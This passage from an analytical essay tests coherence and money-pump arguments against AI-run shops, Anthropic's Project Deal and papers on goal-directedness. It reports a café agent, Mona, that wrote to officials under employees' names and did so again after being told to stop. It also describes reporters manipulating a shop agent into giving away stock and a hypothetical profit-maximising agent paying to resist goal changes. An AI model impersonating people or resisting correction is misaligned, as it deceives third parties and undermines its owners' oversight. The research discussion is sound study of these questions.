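According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent, Claudius, into giving away its entire inventory, and the business went bankrupt. Saporiti, in *Andon Market opens in San Francisco shop run by artificial intelligence*, describes the result as a sort of socialist revolution. Accounts of the loss range from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. The reporters only had to convince Claudius to set every price to zero, which didn't require finding a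 cycle in its preferences over snacks.

### A shop and a café

Andon Labs then opened its own businesses. In April 2026 it gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, a corporate credit card, internet access and $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. By September Luna had $60,000 left, according to a Slashdot report on a visit by the local news site SFGate. SFGate found odd stock and no other customers, and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. So most of this loss probably didn't involve an adversary.

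The adversary with the best opportunities to exploit Luna, an AI store manager, was an employee, who was there every day and could learn what Luna overlooked in a way that a passing customer couldn't. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The worker had also left the shop during shifts and charged snacks to its credit card. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Thornley's rule for agents with incomplete preferences works only if the agent remembers what it has turned down, and an agent that loses track of a written policy may forget that too.

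The other business is a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages the café, and human baristas make the coffee. PBS's *The barista is human* reported early sales of over $5,700 and said the agent seemed to be struggling to make a profit.

Mona bought unsuitable groceries from suppliers who, like the taxi drivers, weren't trying to exploit anybody. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

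Mona also deceived people. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name.

The café still wasn't profitable in November, and making the agent fully coherent wouldn't bring in customers. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

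### Project Deal

In these businesses, people mostly took advantage of a model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put models on both sides. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in a market on Slack, where the agents haggled and closed deals without asking their humans. In the real run they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. (One of them ended up with a second copy of a snowboard he already owned.)

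Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the same market. In the real run and one of the simulations, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two simulations, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
| --- | --- |
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
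| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating (4 is even) | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

The two price estimates use all 782 deals from the four runs. Anthropic warns that they may be too high if Opus agents also chose better opportunities. The median item cost $12, so the differences are sizeable. A person who made the average number of trades, nearly three sales and three purchases per run, would have been roughly $15 worse off per run with a Haiku agent than with an Opus agent.

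In one case a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The difference in price needn't be an inconsistency that somebody could exploit. If the seller would accept anything over $30 and the buyer would pay up to $70, either price leaves both of them better off than no deal. Coherent preferences determine those two limits but not the price between them, so a fully coherent Haiku agent could still have settled for $38.

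The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily explain. Whether users notice matters for the repair test, because a user who doesn't know about a loss won't pay to prevent it. Tougher instructions might not have helped either. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its chance of a sale or, after allowing for higher asking prices, on what it earned.

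### What kind of loss each one was

The table sorts the main incidents by cause. Some of the labels are judgement calls, particularly for the cubes.

| Incident | Cause | Would full coherence have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounts and free goods in the office | Social pressure | No |
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Inconsistent prices, or ignorance of the cost | Perhaps |
| Return of the discount codes | Inconsistent policy over time | Perhaps |
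| Unproven claim about the vote | False information | No |
| Newsroom giveaway | Persuasion | No |
| Eggs and canned tomatoes | Factual mistakes, with no adversary | No |
| Snacks on the shop's card | Dishonest employee | No |
| Worse prices for people with Haiku | Stronger bargainer | No |

None of the eight cases is a demonstrated preference cycle, and full coherence would have prevented at most two of them. The cubes are the better candidate of the two, because Claudius would pay a supplier more for a cube than it charged the customer, which left it open to a sure loss. But if it quoted the low price because it wrongly believed that cubes were cheap, its prices were consistent with its beliefs, and it needed the invoice to correct that belief.

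The classification also depends on what Claudius wanted, since a money pump has to leave the agent worse off by its own preferences. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions as a friend who wants to be nice would. If Claudius would rather please a customer than keep $50, then giving away a $50 cube isn't a mistake by its own standards, and Anthropic bears the loss. Making such an agent more coherent might cost Anthropic more, since it would grant the requests it now occasionally refuses.

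Gustafsson's money pumps assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, so they don't cover losses that occur because someone changed those preferences. An agent can satisfy every axiom before a persuasive message and every axiom after it, and still lose its whole stock in between. Some of Claudius's losses could be read this way. It was supposed to make money and said it would drop the discounts, but then let people talk it out of this. One could therefore say that more of its losses involve inconsistency, because it preferred profit before the conversation and something else afterwards. Protecting an agent from this kind of loss requires something the axioms don't include, such as goals that don't change when a customer asks.

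The lack of money pumps fits Bales's observation that real exploiters usually have other methods, but it is weak evidence that the agents had no exploitable cycles. The shops sold far more than they bought from customers, so there were few chances to trade in a circle. The companies also wrote up the incidents that people found memorable, so their reports would leave out a customer who made 30 cents from a rounding error. An agent that both bought and sold second-hand goods would be a much better test.

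### Who the adversaries were

Most of the customers in Project Vend were unusually interested in making the agent fail. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes this as an advantage of placing agents at AI labs and technology companies, and reports that people at every deployment usually make several attempts a day to fool the agents or jailbreak them (get them to ignore their restrictions). An ordinary office might produce far fewer attempts. But Anthropic's staff stood to gain snacks and metal cubes, while professional fraudsters would have more to gain and no reason to report what they found.

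These attempts also helped with repair, as did checking the records. Andon Labs periodically has a reasoning model search an agent's history for misbehaviour, which finds problems only after they have occurred.

There are only a few cases, and newer models have surpassed the ones involved. A current model might well refuse the discounts that Sonnet 3.7 granted. The variety of opponents seems to be the result least likely to go out of date. They included bored colleagues, journalists, an employee with a company card and, in Project Deal, other AI agents. They differed in their knowledge and their control over offers, and several could exploit things that the others couldn't.

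Other AI systems are likely to become a larger share of an agent's available adversaries. In the mixed runs of Project Deal, an Opus seller got an average of $24.18 from a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. These averages don't adjust for which items changed hands. An agent that does well enough against people, or against copies of itself, can therefore start getting its owner worse deals when the other side upgrades to a stronger model.

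New models may also use different methods. In April 2026 The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM*, a podcast digest, summarised Andon Labs' tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in a simulated vending business. Opus 4.7 made more money, partly through "ruthless" tactics that GPT-5.5 didn't use. A shop agent that had learned to handle its human customers could have much more trouble with a supplier or competitor that used such tactics.

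In September Andon Labs announced Pion and opened a waiting list for it. The platform gives agents email, a phone, a browser and banking so they can run other people's companies. If Andon Labs makes Pion widely available, an adversary could also use it to set up an agent to practise on.

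## From relative coherence to goal-directed behaviour

Whether Claudius made a mistake when it gave away a metal cube depends on its goals. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that for any behaviour, one can invent a utility function for which that behaviour is optimal. Learning that an agent maximises expected utility therefore doesn't help predict what it will do. Goal-directed behaviour is a narrower category. It is behaviour best predicted by supposing that the agent steers the world towards certain outcomes across many situations. If full coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, then relative coherence, which is weaker, doesn't either.

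### The robot that always twitches

Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose its utility function covers whole histories of the world:

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the robot would in fact do } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is the next action. The robot gets one point for every twitch, and no other behaviour could get more, so it is a perfect maximiser. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the rest of the argument before criticising it: some behaviour is harmless, and coherence is compatible with all behaviour, so coherence alone can't imply that AI is dangerous.

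Bales makes the same point with fruit. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, then another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If so, it got what it wanted every time, and the trades only looked like a money pump. Similarly, an airline hasn't money-pumped a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

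An observer can also adjust the probabilities they attribute to the agent. Suppose the observer insists that the taxi agent cares only about money. The agent could still be maximising expected money if it believes that everyone who completes the circuit has a 10% chance of winning $10,000. It would then be paying $150 for a chance it values at $1,000.

Bales concludes that the model is informative only if there are independent limits on the utilities and probabilities we can attribute to the agent. For probabilities, it might be enough to argue that advanced AI will be fairly well calibrated. For utilities, Bales suggests studying how current training methods shape AI systems, or arguing that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions, which take less computation. The twitching robot's function is about as complex as possible, because it has to specify the right twitch for every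 possible history. But each of these limits is a substantial assumption about AI, and the original argument was attractive because it seemed to require hardly any.

The same problem affects relative coherence. A money pump leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences, and an observer can always reinterpret those preferences. The simplest solution is to measure the loss in something that doesn't depend on them, such as money. The taxi agent's owner is $150 poorer regardless of what the agent enjoys, and a developer can stop the losses without settling what the agent wanted. So relative coherence is testable when the stakes are money or goods that belong to somebody. Elsewhere, it is a nearly empty claim without independent evidence of what the agent wants.

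### Utilities over final outcomes

Wentworth and Lorell think that the triviality argument usually reflects a misunderstanding. In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), they argue that coherence is about whether an agent maximises utility over some specific kind of thing, not over anything whatsoever. (They add that Shah knew this and was making a different point.)

In their theorem, an agent moves through a series of states, every action has a certain effect, and only the final state has any value. The value of being in state *S* at time *t* is therefore the value of the best final state the agent can still reach:

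$$V(S,t)=\max_{S'}V(S',t+1)$$

where *S′* can be any state within one step of *S*.

Consider a robot in a building with a red, a green and a blue room. At every step it could move to any room, but it always stays where it is. If this behaviour is optimal, red must be worth at least as much as green, because the robot stays in the red room when it starts there. Green must also be worth at least as much as red, since the robot stays in the green room when it starts there. The same reasoning applies to blue. The robot's behaviour is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are worth the same, in which case any other behaviour would be optimal too.

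The general proof works the same way. If an agent picks A over B in one state, and B over A in another state at the same time step, then the final states it reaches from A and from B must have equal value. If a chain of these reversals connects all the final states, only equal values fit the behaviour. Otherwise, some unequal values also fit.

So coherence does exclude some behaviour when utility depends only on the final state, and the proof involves no trades or adversaries. But this result depends mainly on the restriction on utility. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if earlier steps can also have value, any behaviour can be optimal again. Their proof also fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, as real agents usually are.

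The theorem also doesn't show that the robot loses anything. An agent with incomplete preferences might behave the same way, keeping the Fabergé egg or the wedding album, whichever it already has. This pattern doesn't fit any assignment of unequal values to the two items, but the agent never ends up with something it likes less than what it could have had.

A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asks why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have utilities of this restricted kind. This seems to be the right question, but we can't answer it with a theorem because the answer depends on how people train AI.

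### Ngo's doubts about real behaviour

The axioms describe an agent's preferences at one moment, between hypothetical gambles with known probabilities. Somebody who observes a real agent sees a single series of actions, taken over time and with imperfect information. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that there is no good way to extend the axioms to such a series of actions.

If preferences are about whole histories, then Shah's construction applies and no behaviour is incoherent. If they are about the state of the world at a single time, they leave out some ordinary goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read their book in each of the next thousand years. No single state of the world contains enough information to settle whether this has happened.

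Real agents also never return to exactly the same state. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later by then remembers having refused. Most people would ignore that difference, but the axioms allow an agent to care about it enormously. Ngo recommends that we stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and discuss goal-directedness instead, even though it is more subjective.

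One reply in the discussion of Ngo's argument was to group together histories that nobody optimising the agent would bother to distinguish. This works well for a shop, whose owner cares about the cash and stock at the end of the day, not what the agent remembers. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, because its developers care about thousands of things, including how it behaves along the way.

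### Grace's force towards goal-directedness

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can make some behaviour much less likely. Also, finding a utility function that would make an agent's behaviour coherent doesn't show that the agent has that utility function.

In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The program may only want to agree to offers, in which case this is no loss by its own standards. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these aims differently in each decision, it is wasting at least $52 a year by those standards. The program, its developer and its user then all have a reason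 to change it, and the change will affect its behaviour.

Grace describes such reasons as a force for coherence, which can act through the agent itself, its makers or its competitors, and expects this force to make agents more goal-directed as well. Suppose an agent doesn't mind whether it trades a red ball for ten blue balls or for fifteen. Reform is likely to leave it with a fixed rate, such as twelve, and unlikely to give it an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. The new agent resembles the old one but wastes less effort, so it makes more progress in the direction it was already going. Similarly, somebody who works for a cause on six days out of ten, and against it on the other four, achieves about as much as they would by working for it for two days. Grace thinks reforms of this kind will rarely produce anything like the twitching robot.

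Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. It hasn't been strong enough to stop humans from making the Allais choices, even after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, lists four conditions that an agent would have to meet to reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
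- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

The second condition depends on the available adversaries. If nobody can exploit a flaw and it wastes very little, the agent has no reason to prioritise fixing it, even if it meets the other three conditions.

Training can also reduce some kinds of incoherence without any effort by the agent. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2026) study models that learn from existing data and choose actions by predicting which ones would go with reaching a goal. This method has a structural flaw, which they call incoherence. They prove that retraining such a model on its own actions reduces the flaw and improves results. Incoherence in their sense isn't the same as violating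 the axioms, but the retraining is an example of Grace's force acting through an agent's makers.

Grace seems right that the force is towards goal-directed behaviour. But if reform leaves an agent similar to what it was, it probably doesn't change the scope of the agent's goals either. A shop agent that cares about this week's sales would become less wasteful, but would still care about this week's sales.

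### One shop, three agents

Real AI-run shops have been a poor test for money pumps because they hardly ever bought anything back from customers. Suppose instead that an AI agent runs a shop that buys and sells second-hand cameras. Customers can make as many offers as they like and can use software to plan them, but they can't force the agent to trade and don't know anything relevant that it doesn't. The agent has a complete record of its past trades. Here are three ways to build the agent.

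A **profit maximiser** estimates what each camera will sell for and accepts a trade only if it raises the profit the agent expects to make over the next ten years, counting unsold stock. Its probabilities are consistent, and every trade it accepts is a gain on average by those probabilities, so a series of such trades can't lose money in every outcome.

**A rule-follower.** This agent has no opinion about what cameras are worth. It trades only for cash, and accepts any price within limits set by the owner, subject to a rule against reversing a trade at a loss. For each model of camera, it never pays more than the lowest price at which it has sold one, and never charges less than the highest price it has paid for one. If it has sold a certain model for $120, it won't buy one for $150, but it might buy one for $110. Every price it has paid for a model is therefore no higher than every price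 at which it has sold that model. If a customer buys and sells equal numbers of each model, the shop can't end up with less money than it started with. (The shop doesn't sell kits. If it did, a customer could buy a kit, split it up and sell back the parts for more, so the rule would have to cover combinations too.)

This agent has incomplete preferences because it cares about both profit and having an interesting collection, with no fixed exchange rate between them. It has no preference between a rare folding camera and a rare panoramic one, even if somebody adds $20 to either. But it remembers what it has turned down and never chooses anything worse, so it won't pay to get back a camera it could have kept for free.

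A customer could make offers to each agent for a month without finding a money pump. All three designs were certain to pass this test, so passing it gives no evidence about which kind of agent is running the shop. Somebody who thought the three equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards.

But they behave very differently when the choice isn't about cameras:

| Agent | Does it seek more resources? | Does it resist changes to its goals? |
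| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit maximiser | Yes, if they raise its long-run profit | Yes, if it foresees the change and can prevent it |
| Rule-follower | No | No |
| Incomplete preferences | It prefers more money, other things being equal | Only if it prefers its present goals to the new ones |

The profit maximiser can use cheaper credit, a second shop and anything else that raises its profit over ten years. Suppose the owner plans to change its goal to pleasing customers, and it expects to make $50,000 a year with its current goal but only $30,000 with the new one. The change would reduce its expected profit by $200,000 over ten years, so the agent would pay up to that amount to prevent it.

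The rule-follower doesn't compare futures at all. If the owner rewrites the rule, it follows the new one.

For the third agent, the answer depends on where the developer has put the gaps in its preferences. If it has no preference between keeping its present goals and getting new ones, and adding some money to either option doesn't change that, it has no reason to resist the change. It might resist anyway, since it has no reason not to, so the developer would want to add a rule that leaves such decisions to the owner. Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist being switched off relies on similar gaps.

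The owner may still choose the profit maximiser. If camera prices fall below what the rule-follower paid, it can't sell its old stock, whereas the profit maximiser would sell at a loss and buy something more promising. But this is pressure to make money, and it would be just as strong if no customer ever tried to money-pump any of them.

### What relative coherence does support

All three agents fit a narrower prediction. In situations that come up often, a capable agent will handle money and other tradable resources consistently. It won't regularly sell a camera for $100 and buy it back for $120.

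Money matters here because an adversary can take it from the agent and spend it. An agent might also have circular preferences about the order in which it dusts the shelves, but an adversary would have little to gain from exploiting them. Money is also involved in almost every trade, so an adversary who finds that the agent has mispriced one item can often profit from the mistake by trading another.

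Frequent losses are easier to notice and more worthwhile to fix. If the agent prices 10,000 cameras a month, it or its owner will soon discover most of the flaws that customers can exploit. But if it negotiates a lease once every five years, it could have circular preferences about leases for decades without anyone finding out.

Such an agent may look like an expected utility maximiser within its camera business, and modelling it as one could predict its prices well. But the utility function that fits its prices is about cameras and cash, so it doesn't imply anything about whether the agent wants a second shop or how it would react to an order to shut down.

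Predicting long-range goals would take further premises, such as these:

1. The agent cares about outcomes, and not mainly about following rules or performing certain actions.
2. Its goals have no limit in time, place or amount.
3. The preferences it reveals when somebody asks it to choose also guide its other behaviour.
4. It can keep working towards the same outcome through a long series of steps.

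The best evidence for the first premise comes from training. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and so encodes an objective explicitly. If developers reward an agent for its bank balance at the end of a simulated year, training will penalise circular trades, even though some utility function is consistent with them. The agent may still not adopt the reward as its own goal. *Math for AI safety* says a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

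Bales illustrates the second premise with a utility function that assigns one unit to every chess game won, anywhere and at any time. An agent with this goal could always use more resources and would have a reason to keep itself running. Trading with the public wouldn't give a shop agent goals this broad. But a company could create them deliberately or carelessly, for instance by training an agent to maximise profit without limiting for how long or by what means.

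### Preferences that don't motivate

The third premise can be tested directly. Language models can give answers that fit a single utility scale, and some researchers worry that such a scale reflects goals nobody intended. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer.

They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. A utility scale fitted to some of a model's choices predicted an average of 94.4% of its other choices. They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each task was part of a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third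 of that model's own utility scale in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
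| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Larger gaps in utility didn't change the result, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote the essays. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than with nothing at stake.

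Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer long-range goals from questionnaires. However, training may also explain the result. Developers want an assistant to write equally good essays whichever country benefits, so the models may have learned to ignore this kind of incentive. The models did write worse when the prize would go to a harmful cause, a case their training had probably covered. So consequences can affect their work, and the experiment doesn't show that the models have no goals.

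Preferences may also show up in other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the latest frontier models.

So in the camera shop example, a developer can't rely on interviewing the agent, because it might rank every camera consistently in a questionnaire and still price them inconsistently at work, or the other way round.

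### Errors that vary at random

The last of the four premises, that an agent can keep steering towards one outcome over many steps, is the subject of the study by Hägele and colleagues that found more varied errors with longer reasoning. They divide a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers change between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

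This is a different property from incoherence in the sense of money pumps, and an agent can have either without the other. Suppose a camera is worth $100:

| Agent | Error-incoherence | Can a customer pump it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always prices the camera at $90 | 0% | No, because it buys and sells at the same price |
| Prices it at $90 or $110 at random | 100% | Yes, by buying at $90 and selling back at $110 |
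| Always prefers camera A to B, B to C, and C to A | 0% | Yes, if it doesn't look ahead or remember |

There is no correct answer to compare the third agent's choices with, but it makes the same choices every time, so they have no variance. The agent that always says $90 will still lose money to people who know the camera is worth more, but this is exploitation only in the broad sense.

A high incoherence score can also be harmless. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique on an online forum, points out that a model with tiny errors would count as almost entirely incoherent if those errors were random, while a rock would be perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the study accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The critique also argues that most of the experiments don't show larger models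 becoming more incoherent. The study reports that the effect of size depends on the experiment, but that larger models were more incoherent in several settings.

The finding about longer reasoning is better supported. In the main experiment, Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models spent on them. Another forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, objects that this experiment doesn't settle the paper's conclusion. Questions that take longer also tend to be harder, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. But they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence with similar accuracy. Even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes random errors, since a model may reason for longer when it is already unsure.

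One of their examples bears directly on whether an agent would resist changes to its goals. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. It is hard to conclude from any one of those answers that the model has a settled goal of self-preservation.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

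Long business simulations show something similar. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that carry out long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine company. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures didn't clearly depend on how full the model's working memory was.

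Such failures may become less common. Averaging several attempts divides the variance by their number, so 32 attempts leave about a thirty-second of it. This is easy for exam questions but often impossible for actions in the world, since a shop can't sell the same camera 32 times and average the results. Agents can also check and correct their own work, and there are now newer models than the ones in these studies.

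If random errors do shrink, errors caused by a wrong training objective may matter more. Hägele and colleagues measured errors on tasks where they thought the objective was close to what people wanted. They worry that where the objective is wrong, its effects will dominate, because more capable models will make fewer errors of every other kind. A shop agent trained to maximise revenue when the owner wanted profit would then get steadily better at raising revenue by selling cameras at a loss.
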